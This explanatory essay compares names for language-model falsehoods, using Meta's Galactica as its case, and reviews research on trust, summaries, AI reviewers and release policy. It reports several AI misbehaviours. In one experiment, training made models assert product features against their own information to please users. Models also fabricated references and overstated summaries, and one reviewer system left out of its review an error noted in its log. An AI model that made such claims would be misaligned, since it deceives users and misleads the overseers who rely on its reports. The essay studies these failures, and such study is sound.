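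After this training, Llama-3-8b claimed far more often that the product had the feature. Such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases where its information showed the opposite, and from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases where it had no information. The index rose by 0.285. Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of responses got the top rating. The models' estimates of the truth changed much less than their claims, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

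This does not fit confabulation well, because a model that has the product's specifications has no gap to fill. It also makes bullshit a matter of degree, because training can move a model from one towards the other of two kinds of false claim that Liang and colleagues distinguish: honest mistakes, which reflect a wrong belief, and claims made without regard to what the model believes.

The experiment provides little evidence of how common either is in science, because the models were small and the researchers rewarded them for pleasing shoppers. The index also needs a varied set of statements, because an honest model tested only on statements it considered true would assert them all, leaving no correlation to calculate. A critic who denies that models have beliefs need not accept that a multiple-choice probability is a belief.

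The team also counted four kinds of misleading language. The most relevant to science is paltering, or using true statements to give a false impression. After the training, paltering became the most harmful of the four to shoppers' choices. A summary of a drug's successful trials that leaves out the failed ones would mislead a doctor in the same way, and a sentence-by-sentence check would find no false statements. But these counts are less reliable than the index. Another language model did the labelling. It matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

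### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, put the fault in the provider's design choices. By "careless speech" they mean text that answers a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as truthful, and that has at least one of seven defects:

- false or invented statements
- sources that represent only one viewpoint
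- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references that do not come from the texts they name
- inaccurate summaries of the texts it cites

In one of their examples, someone asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, was indicted, though he never had been. Bing described a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* article that discussed the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump.

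Wachter and colleagues think "bullshit" would describe a model with no constraints. Developers train current assistants towards truth, along with helpfulness, harmlessness and other goals, so truth has some influence on what the models produce. Wachter and colleagues call these models "incidental truth tellers", because their accurate answers result from probability and human feedback rather than from any intention to be truthful.

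They also state that language models have no internal conception of confidence, but newer evidence counts against this. In the SimpleQA experiment, abstaining after two conflicting answers improved the score once errors were penalized, which shows that the variation among a model's answers helps predict whether they are right.

The definition itself is harder to refute because it sets a standard of conduct, but its breadth is a more practical problem. A correct paragraph without references or caveats could count as careless speech, as could much of an ordinary textbook. The authors concede that people can reasonably disagree about particular cases.

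### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random. On this account, a language model succeeds only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form".

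The idea goes back to a 2020 thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two stranded people send each other. When one of them faces a bear and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus can't send a useful reply because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller argue that language pairs forms with meanings, and that the cable carries only the forms.

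Bender was applying this to search engines eight months before Galactica. In an interview, University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), she warned that language models "will just make stuff up". Her response to Galactica, which The Decoder reported, was that language models have no access to "truth", or to any information beyond "the distribution of word forms in their training data". Her full argument has two premises and a conclusion:

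1. A language model learns only the distribution of word forms in its training text.
2. That distribution gives it no access to truth.
3. Its true statements are therefore true by accident.

Bender (2024) writes in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* that if someone uses a language model for search and the output is correct, "this is just by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* describes a lecture in which she compared such use to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random.

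Premise 1 describes Galactica's training accurately. It is less accurate for current assistants, because developers also train them on problems where a program checks the answer and the reward depends on being correct. The blog essay *Polly wants a better argument* objects that critics use an argument about one training method to dismiss all large language models.

The premise is ambiguous even for a base model. Training rewards only good predictions, but a model may have to learn more than word patterns to make them. Completing "Three plus five equals" correctly is prediction, and so is completing a sum that appears nowhere in the training text, which is much easier for a model that has learned to add. A comment on *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* points out that Bender and Koller's paper considered "Three plus five equals" beyond any pure language model, but models passed that limit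 long ago.

**Premise 2** is true if "access" means being able to check a statement against the world, which Galactica could not do for Schiff's doctorate. The premise is false if it means that word patterns carry no information about what is true. People wrote most of the training text to report things they had found out, so the patterns depend partly on the facts. Otherwise Galactica could hardly have named the right paper as often as it did in its citation test.

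A model's internal activity also contains signals of whether a statement is true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a separate program to tell true statements from false ones using only this activity, and it did clearly better than chance. The signals are imperfect and do not always control the output, as DeepSeek-V3's conflicting guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday show. Word patterns also mislead models when a falsehood is popular, which is one reason Galactica did so badly on TruthfulQA.

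The conclusion depends on what "by chance" means. A stopped clock is right by chance in the strongest sense, because its hands stay in the same place whatever the time is. Galactica did better on papers that its training text cited more often, so it was right by chance only in a weaker sense: it was unreliable and gave no warning when it was wrong. Bender's own post fits this weaker reading, because it considers a system that is right 95% of the time, which a Magic 8 ball could not be. She argues that such a system may be more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people trust it more and are less able to catch its errors.

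### Proofs, and the critics' best reply

Mathematics is the hardest case for the strong reading. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs by its model for five Olympiad problems. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that by August 2026 language models were refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems. On 6 October, OpenAI posted a separate, larger batch of 722 mathematics manuscripts, and the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported that about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code. A model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training text, because the text doesn't contain one. Luck doesn't explain the results either, since a 100-step proof in which each step had an even chance of being valid would be valid throughout about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

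Critics can rightly answer that the checker, not the model, guarantees the truth of such proofs. Bender makes a similar concession about computer code, where running a program exposes many of its errors. But a checker can only reject bad proofs, so it cannot explain why a model produces good ones often enough to find. Models also produce correct proofs in ordinary prose. In First Proof, a 2026 trial with ten problems, experts thought five proofs by an OpenAI model and about six by Google DeepMind's Aletheia were correct, though they disagreed about one of Aletheia's, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

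A better reply, based on the wording of the 2021 paper, is that formal proof is a task a system can approach by "manipulating linguistic form". Lean accepts or rejects a proof by applying rules to symbols, without checking any facts about the world. A model could become superb at this and still have no way of finding out when Schiff received his doctorate. This reply limits what the proofs show, and it preserves Bender's argument for biographies, citations and experimental results, where it matters most for Galactica. But arithmetic is formal too, and Bender and Koller had argued that a simple sum was beyond such a model. The reply also means that "manipulating linguistic form" now includes solving open mathematical problems, which makes the phrase a much weaker criticism than it was in 2021.

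Bender has another argument that needs neither premise. She thinks a chatbot would be a poor way to find information even if it were reliably right, because it spares users the work of refining a question, comparing sources and learning which ones to trust. She doesn't think retrieval solves this problem, because a summary discourages people from opening the documents behind it and may leave out something important without their noticing. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, has a similar view of his own field, which more accurate models would not address either. He calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

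### One right reference and one invented one

Suppose a researcher asks a model twice which paper introduced a method. The first answer is correct, and the second names a paper that does not exist. The prompt and the model's parameters are the same both times, and only the random sampling differs.

| Name | The correct reference | The invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Normal working | A fault |
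| Confabulation | A memory | A filled gap |
| Bullshit (Hicks, Humphries and Slater) | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Careless speech | Careless if it gives no sign of uncertainty | Careless |
| Stochastic parrot | True by accident | False, by the same process |

"Hallucination" and the everyday sense of "confabulation" imply two different processes, but there was only one. Farquhar's narrower definition of confabulation avoids this problem because it requires only that the wrong answer be arbitrary, and this answer was arbitrary.

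"Bullshit" and "stochastic parrot" apply equally to both answers, which is accurate in that the same mechanism produced them. But they would also apply equally to a model that gave the correct paper half the time and to one that gave it once in a million attempts, a difference that would matter to a researcher choosing between the two. The Bullshit Index could help here, although two answers are too few to calculate it. If the model, when asked separately, rated the invented paper as unlikely to exist, it disregarded its own estimate when it cited the paper. The citation was an honest mistake if the model rated the paper as likely to exist.

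"Careless speech" comes closest to describing the user's problem. Wachter and colleagues say a model should signal uncertainty when, for example, its answers vary widely. A researcher who asked only once would get no warning with either reference, so both answers are defective, including the correct one. The name does not explain why the model was uncertain, but the account of rare facts and sampling already does.

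### The promises made for Galactica

All these names describe the output or how it is produced. In *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, an article in *AI & Society*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) also look at what Meta promised. They attribute the demo's failure to the gap between the model, the publicity and the way people used the website. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had also produced embarrassing output a few months earlier, but Meta had documented its limits more fully and made more modest claims about it. They also draw on Ross Taylor's account that the team had about eight people, far fewer than other teams building such models, and that it was overstretched at the launch and "lost situational awareness".

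Their second argument concerns abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for forming a new hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. They hold that language models can find unnoticed patterns in their data, which they call weak abduction, but cannot produce genuinely new hypotheses. The refuted conjectures of 2026 show that models can produce new results, so the training text limits them less than the article suggests. These results don't settle the matter, because refuting a conjecture is a different task from explaining an unexpected laboratory observation.

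The third argument would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. If scientists let a language model organise the literature, it could steer them towards work that is already prominent and reduce the chance discoveries that come from unsystematic reading. The article includes no measurements of this, but Galactica's own evaluation offers some support, as it found a bias towards well-known papers. Of the names in the table, only "careless speech" covers this problem, through its requirement that sources be representative.

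### Blame, remedy and law

"Hallucination" makes the error look like a malfunction of the model. Edwards warned that this lets the model's makers blame the program instead of taking responsibility. The word is also convenient in disclaimers, such as the advice on Google's help pages that "Gemini can hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual". Hicks, Humphries and Slater blame people, including the user who passes on a chatbot's text without caring whether it is true. Wachter and colleagues hold the provider responsible, whereas LeCun blamed Galactica's users.

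The names also lead to different repairs. Someone who thinks a model misperceives will connect it to better sources. Someone who thinks it fills gaps will supply the missing facts or train it to abstain. The shop experiment suggests changing what training rewards, because the models there already had the facts. Bender advises against using language models to look things up at all. A developer can combine the first three repairs, and probably has to in order to address all five kinds of error. Retrieval helps with an invented title, for example, but doesn't stop a model from overstating a result to please its user.

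The choice of name could matter most in law. Rules against deception usually depend on what somebody knew or intended, so they are difficult to apply to a program. A court can apply a duty of care without deciding whether a model has beliefs, because the duty depends on whether the provider took sufficient precautions. Wachter and colleagues reviewed European Union law as it stood in 2024 and found few duties to tell the truth, most of them limited to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The most promising precedent they found was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

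Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty on providers to reduce careless speech. According to the University of Oxford's (2024) summary, providers would have to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output. The difficulty is deciding what counts as true. The researchers want this done through open, democratic processes, which would be easier for the date of a satellite launch than for an unresolved scientific dispute.

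Existing law covers some of what Galactica produced. Advice to eat crushed glass could cause physical injury, and a paper falsely attributed to a real researcher might damage his reputation. An invented transit of Venus injures no one in particular, so only a duty to the public would cover it.

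## Why scientific form makes errors hard to catch

A false statement does more harm if readers fail to notice it. Michael Black complained that Galactica's wrong answers sounded authoritative, and that impression comes from features anyone can look for in a text:

- technical terms in the combinations that specialists use
- citations where a specialist would expect them
- standard notation and units
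- hedges in the usual places, such as "suggests" in a conclusion
- the layout of a paper, from abstract to references
- numbers of a believable size

A text can have all of these features and still be false. In December 2022, Gao, Howard and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 medical papers and asked for abstracts in the style of the journals that published them (*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, 2023). ChatGPT had no data, so it made up every result, but its patient numbers still correlated with those in the real papers (0.76 on a logarithmic scale). It had learned from its training text that studies of a common condition like high blood pressure enrol more people than studies of a rare one like monkeypox. It was less good at layout, and only 8 of the 50 abstracts had the journal's headings.

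### When good form is evidence

People usually need years of study to use a field's vocabulary and notation correctly, so a well-formed paper is some evidence of a competent author. Suppose half the manuscripts on an editor's desk are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written manuscript then has an 80% chance of being sound. If language models make 80% of the unsound manuscripts well written too, that chance falls to 50%, and the editor can no longer use good writing as evidence that a manuscript is sound.

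In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how the complexity of writing relates to quality in 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among recent papers with no trace of a language model, but with a lower chance among papers that showed traces of one. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

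The study cannot show that language models caused the reversal. The team detected model use from abstracts alone and would have missed authors who edited the output heavily. Weaker researchers may also rely on the models more. Either way, an editor who treats complex prose as a sign of quality would be misled. Judging papers by their prose was also unfair before language models, because it favored researchers fluent in English. After they began using the models, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive. The increase was smaller among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

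### The argument from authority of form

Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess, of Queensland University of Technology, tested Galactica on their own fields. In *A galaxy of deep science fakes* (2022), they called its output dangerous "precisely because it deploys the tone and structure of authoritative scientific information".

Their argument is that readers take scientific form as a reason to believe a text, and a language model supplies that form whether or not the content is true. Readers will therefore accept more falsehoods from it than they would if it wrote in a plainer style. This conclusion also assumes that readers have no other way to catch the errors, or don't use one.

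### Can readers recognize generated text?

Experiments on authorship test the second step by asking readers to pick out generated text, which they should be able to do if models imitate the form badly. Gao and colleagues gave a mixture of real and generated abstracts to four members of their own team, who knew that some were fake. The four recognized 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly suspected 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). They described the abstracts they suspected as vaguer and more formulaic.

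Readers did worse in a later study, *LLM or Human?*, in which Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people with machine learning expertise whether abstracts in their field were human-written, generated by a model, or human-written and then edited by a model. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, about the one in three expected from guessing. They recognized only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts. One participant thought a generated abstract was the work of "a well educated researcher", while another attributed the complicated phrases in a human-written abstract to a model. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one that anyone can download.

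Other groups did somewhat better than chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such experiments, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. The best AI reviewers, including Claude Opus 4.8, classified all 32 proposals correctly, so even recent models' writing has traces that another model can detect.

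Some people can find them too. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested readers on 30 human-written articles and 30 generated ones with the same titles. Five people who often used ChatGPT for writing were highly accurate, while people without that experience were close to chance. Everyone in the study by Akpinar and colleagues had used language models, so some familiarity is not enough. However, a short abstract also offers fewer clues than an article.

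These results support the second step for most readers, but they concern whether readers can tell who wrote an abstract, not whether they can spot its errors. Akpinar and colleagues generated their abstracts from the full text of real papers, so an abstract that every reader took for human writing may have been accurate. A reader who recognizes ChatGPT's style still doesn't know which sentences are false.

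### Do citations make readers trust an answer?

Good experimental evidence supports the first step in the case of citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The nine questions covered subjects such as inflation, gun control and how often adults need vaccines. Participants who saw references trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones.

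Li and Aral assigned the references at random, so the references must have caused the difference. But the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. It was not significant for the questions closest to science, on vaccines and climate change. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the public's trust in references generally than about its trust in references on scientific questions.

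Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants received citations picked at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones.

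Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. When they checked a random citation this way, the advantage over answers without citations disappeared. The average ratings were 7.55 and 7.73 respectively, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that a quick look can protect readers, although the people who looked may already have been suspicious. A fabricated reference would also be harder to catch this way, because its title usually fits the subject.

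Length can have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) describes experiments in which people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

### Warnings, labels and stated confidence

Galactica's website displayed the same warning under every output. Such a warning may make readers more cautious, but they cannot use it to identify which outputs are wrong. If it lowers their trust in everything equally, they will doubt true claims, such as the existence of Gravity Probe B, as much as false ones, such as Schiff's invented doctorate.

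Li and Aral tested a more specific signal, coloured highlighting for passages in which the model had low confidence. The highlighting lowered trust, as did a version that also marked high-confidence passages in green. They also tested a standard explanation of how AI search works, with its advantages and drawbacks, and found no average effect on trust. This is only weak evidence about warnings, because the explanation also reassured readers that good web sources reduce hallucinations.

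In the experiments that Smyth describes, researchers reworded the model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence. Users then became better at judging the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rewording helps only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts whether it is right.

Labeling text as AI-written has had mixed effects on trust. In Li and Aral's study, people who saw answers presented as ordinary search results trusted them more on average than people who believed AI had written the same answers. Among the machine learning specialists, a label made almost no difference to trust in fully generated abstracts, which averaged 0.51 without the label and 0.54 with it on a scale from −2 to 2.

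### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep the usual hedges and still overstate a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

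- described a whole group without saying how many of its members the finding covered
- reported the result in the present tense, as a standing fact, instead of in the past tense
- recommended an action

One study reported that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary leaves out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and adds a claim of safety that the original conclusion did not make.

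For 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had generalized conclusions to begin with, the number of summaries with such conclusions depended heavily on the model and the request:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across all the requests Peters and Chin-Yee tried, the results for the last three models were 26 to 73 percentage points above the original 20%. Asking for accuracy made these models worse, and it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across all the models that received the request. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted it, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. None of the three Claude models differed significantly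 from the original abstracts, so language models can summarize without this fault.

People who summarize research can avoid overgeneralizing. The medical articles had human summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by experts for other experts, and these did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. The gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from a university press office, whose writers have more reason to exaggerate.

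The count covers models from 2023 to early 2025 and includes some harmless changes. Most readers would not object if "coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats" became "coffee does not cause more extra heartbeats", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. But the changes that matter are hard to notice, because words like "suggests" often remain while the doses, patients or time limits disappear. Peters and Chin-Yee found them by comparing each summary with its source, which someone reading only the summary cannot do.

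### AI reviewers and unsound papers

Language models could check papers for errors that people miss, and some journals and conferences already use them as reviewers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-5 write AI research papers with invented results and three other OpenAI models review them. The team set the pass mark so that the reviewers would accept real papers at about the same rate as a leading conference, just under a third. At that mark, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results. At a slightly lower mark, they accepted up to 82%.

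The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. Asking them to look for fabrication produced more warnings but also more acceptances. When asked only to separate fabricated papers from real ones, most did little better than chance.

The test was hard because the reviewers had only the text, and a careful account of invented data may contain no visible contradiction. No human reviewers took the test, so it does not show whether people would have done better.

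Planted errors give a fairer test, because the researchers know that each paper contains errors. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave them to twelve AI reviewing systems. The team's own system, Skepthical, did best in astrophysics, finding 71% of the errors, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best in machine learning, finding 81%.

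The systems caught some kinds of error much more often than others. In astrophysics, the best system found 91% of the numerical errors, but none found more than 47% of the misdescribed citations. Skepthical reached 47% by retrieving and reading the cited papers, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, several systems found more than half of the citation errors without retrieving the papers, probably because their training covered that literature better.

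The coding agent Claude Code found more errors in astrophysics papers when it was told to check. The two versions compared used the same model and tools but had different instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, the agent read each paper, ran no calculations and found 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%. It did not download the cited papers, although it could have.

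A model can also learn the form of a review without learning to find errors. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews but found only 1% of the errors in astrophysics and 2% in machine learning. Its small size may explain much of the result.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because the remaining text still reads well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and some by deleting parts of it. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only those that worked.

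These detection rates may be too optimistic for ordinary papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of the planted contradictions did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to spot. Errors of reasoning can also be much harder to find. On 115 papers with one planted error each, the best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) reported only 27% of the errors. In some of the failures, the error appeared in the system's working log but not in its review.

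AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which someone has to sort out. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. But among the mathematical objections that the leading systems raised to unaltered papers, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and he did not check how many of the other comments were correct.

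### Who can catch the error

Only some readers would notice an error such as mixing up related algorithms, which Galactica did when Snoswell and Burgess used it. Dijkstra's algorithm and the Bellman–Ford algorithm both find the shortest route through a network, but if some links have negative weights, Bellman–Ford still works and Dijkstra's can give a wrong answer. If an explanation described Dijkstra's algorithm as able to handle negative weights, it would still use all the right terms. A specialist would spot the mistake immediately, but a biologist who needed a route-finding program would have no reason to question it. A programmer who had never studied either algorithm could still find the mistake by running Dijkstra's algorithm on a small network with a negative weight.

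Snoswell and Burgess conclude that if users must already be experts to check Galactica's summaries, the model "has no use as an explanatory tool". They write that at best it could be a fancy autocomplete for people who already know the subject. This criticism is fair when checking an explanation takes as much knowledge as writing it, but too strong when checking is easy, as with the small network. A non-expert can also search for a cited title or recalculate a percentage, but may need years of experience to notice that a study has left out an important measure.

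Papers written by people also mislead readers. More than half of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used already had generalized conclusions, though some may have been justified. Some published papers also contain fabricated references. Snoswell and Burgess point out that the literature Galactica learned from favours positive results and confident claims. A model can pass on that bias even when it summarizes a paper accurately, and comparing the two would not reveal it. To detect it, a reader would have to look for other studies of the same question, including any that failed to find the effect.

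## How specialists have judged the risk of release

The specialists who argued about Galactica in 2022 had at least four harms in mind. Users might believe false answers, or deliberately produce fake papers in bulk. Fabricated references might enter published papers, where other authors would copy them. If readers saw enough of this, they might stop trusting scientific papers in general. These harms call for different precautions, since a warning label that may help an honest student does nothing to stop someone who wants a fake paper.

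### What the critics expected

Michael Black was more worried about careless use than fraud. In posts that The Decoder collected, he predicted that Galactica's text "will slip into real scientific submissions", where it would be hard to detect and would influence how people think. Galactica had invented papers under the names of Pumarola and Alldieck, and AI Business quotes his prediction that they would get citations for papers they never wrote, and that other authors would then cite those papers in real ones. He thought this could begin an era of "deep scientific fakes".

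Black also considered a warning about hallucination insufficient, because nobody could take the text back once it was in circulation. If someone pasted a paragraph into a manuscript, the manuscript's readers would not see the website's warning.

Gary Marcus called Galactica a possible "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation". He based this on cost, writing in a December 2022 post for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, while a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 and its owner could keep it. The comparison shows that writing had become cheap, but it is weaker evidence about fake science, since a fraudster also has to get the paper past a journal. Cheaper writing would still help paper mills, businesses that sell fake or worthless papers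 to researchers who need publications.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun answered that people had been predicting misuse of language models for some time and that it largely hadn't happened. The evidence available in November 2022 supported him. Critics had feared a flood of fake news when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Similarly powerful models had since become free to download, but The Decoder noted that the flood did not seem to have arrived. This was weaker evidence about scientific papers, because they often take months to get through peer review and any damage would show up late.

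LeCun also compared Galactica to a driving assistant, a convenience that does not replace the user's own thinking. The comparison implies that authors stay responsible for their papers, as drivers do for their cars. In the comments on *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*, he wrote that some critics had greatly overestimated the risk and not weighed the benefits fairly. He likened condemning Galactica for what it wrote about eating crushed glass to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

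Andrew Gelman, the Columbia statistician who wrote the blog entry, replied that he had no idea whether the good would outweigh the bad, and said the same of the printing press. Another commenter objected that the makers of a tool share responsibility for its effects, even when someone else misuses it.

The knife comparison works for deliberate misuse, because a person who stabs someone knows what they are doing. It works poorly for the harm that worried Black, because a student who asked for an article on the gravitational constant and came away with a false biography of Leonard Schiff would not have misused the model.

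### Ng's middle position

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, supported the research but criticized the release. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter to his readers the week after the launch, he called the work technically impressive and saw "potential for exciting use cases", but also a risk of large-scale fakery. He wrote that nobody had a good framework for weighing the two, and that opinions differed widely.

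He would have preferred Meta to assess the model more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through limited-access trials. These could show whether Galactica was useful to people outside Meta and give the team time to find ways to reduce the harm. He wanted the team to document its reasoning clearly. He also asked critics for "less vitriol" and praised the researchers for responding quickly to the community's concerns.

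Ng thought that part of the reaction to Galactica came from distrust of Meta, whose social networks many people blamed for polarization and disinformation. A few months earlier, the much smaller company Stability AI had released the image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. Ng did not find this double standard necessarily unfair, because a company's record matters and a large company can get a new product adopted quickly. LeCun saw the same cause and called it prejudice. If they are right about the cause, the strength of the outcry is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was.

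### Staged release

Ng's proposal resembles staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and watches for harm before each new step. The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI was concerned that people would use it to generate fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. OpenAI reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

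That result may mean that the caution gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI also did not fully control the delay, since two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019. With GPT-3, OpenAI gradually expanded access instead of releasing larger versions in stages. It kept the model on its own servers, so it could also revoke users' access.

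Meta took neither route with Galactica and released all five sizes at once, along with the website. A small trial would almost certainly have revealed the main problem, since Ernest Davis needed only two prompts to find it. It would have revealed less about paper mills, because volunteers in a research trial are unlikely to behave like fraudsters.

### Marginal risk

A list of bad outputs doesn't show how much harm a release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues addressed this in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed judging a downloadable model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Their method has six steps:

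1. Identify the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found that the research of the time was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open foundation models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technologies. Nobody had assessed Galactica's marginal risk before its release, but the paper's method for doing so fits the case well.

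An honest researcher might copy a false statement or a fabricated reference from the model's output into a paper. A paper mill might use the model to write papers for sale. These threats are different enough to need separate treatment.

**The existing risk.** Both problems were older than Galactica. Authors already made errors in their references, and paper mills were a large business. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, a trend that began before ChatGPT. Fraudsters did not need a language model to generate papers. SCIgen, a simple program that MIT students wrote as a joke in 2005, assembles nonsensical computer science papers from templates, and in 2014 two publishers withdrew more than 120 such papers. By November 2022 people could also use GPT-3 through OpenAI or download BLOOM.

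Peer reviewers, editors and retractions already offered some protection. But reviewers mostly judge methods and arguments, and few look up every reference. Software that flags copied text doesn't help with a paper that a model has newly generated.

**Evidence of added risk.** Galactica made scientific text easier to get. A visitor could type one line and get an article with formulas and references, while GPT-3 needed more careful prompting. But Galactica also had more scientific knowledge than most of the alternatives, so an honest user might have fared worse with one of those. It also made first drafts easier for paper mills to produce. The team had not tested how much honest users or paper mills would gain, and two days of public use were too short to find out.

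**The ease of defence.** Fabricated references were the easiest problem to fix. The team had the papers in its training corpus, so the website could have looked up each generated title and hidden any that matched nothing. This check would not have caught Schiff's false doctorate, and people who downloaded the model could have left it out. Meta could close the website within minutes but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

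The conclusion depends heavily on how many people would use the output without checking it, which nobody knew. It also depends on what other companies were about to release.

### ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, two weeks after the Galactica launch, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT also gave plausible but wrong answers, and called fixing this "challenging". ChatGPT stayed online and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in them were fake.

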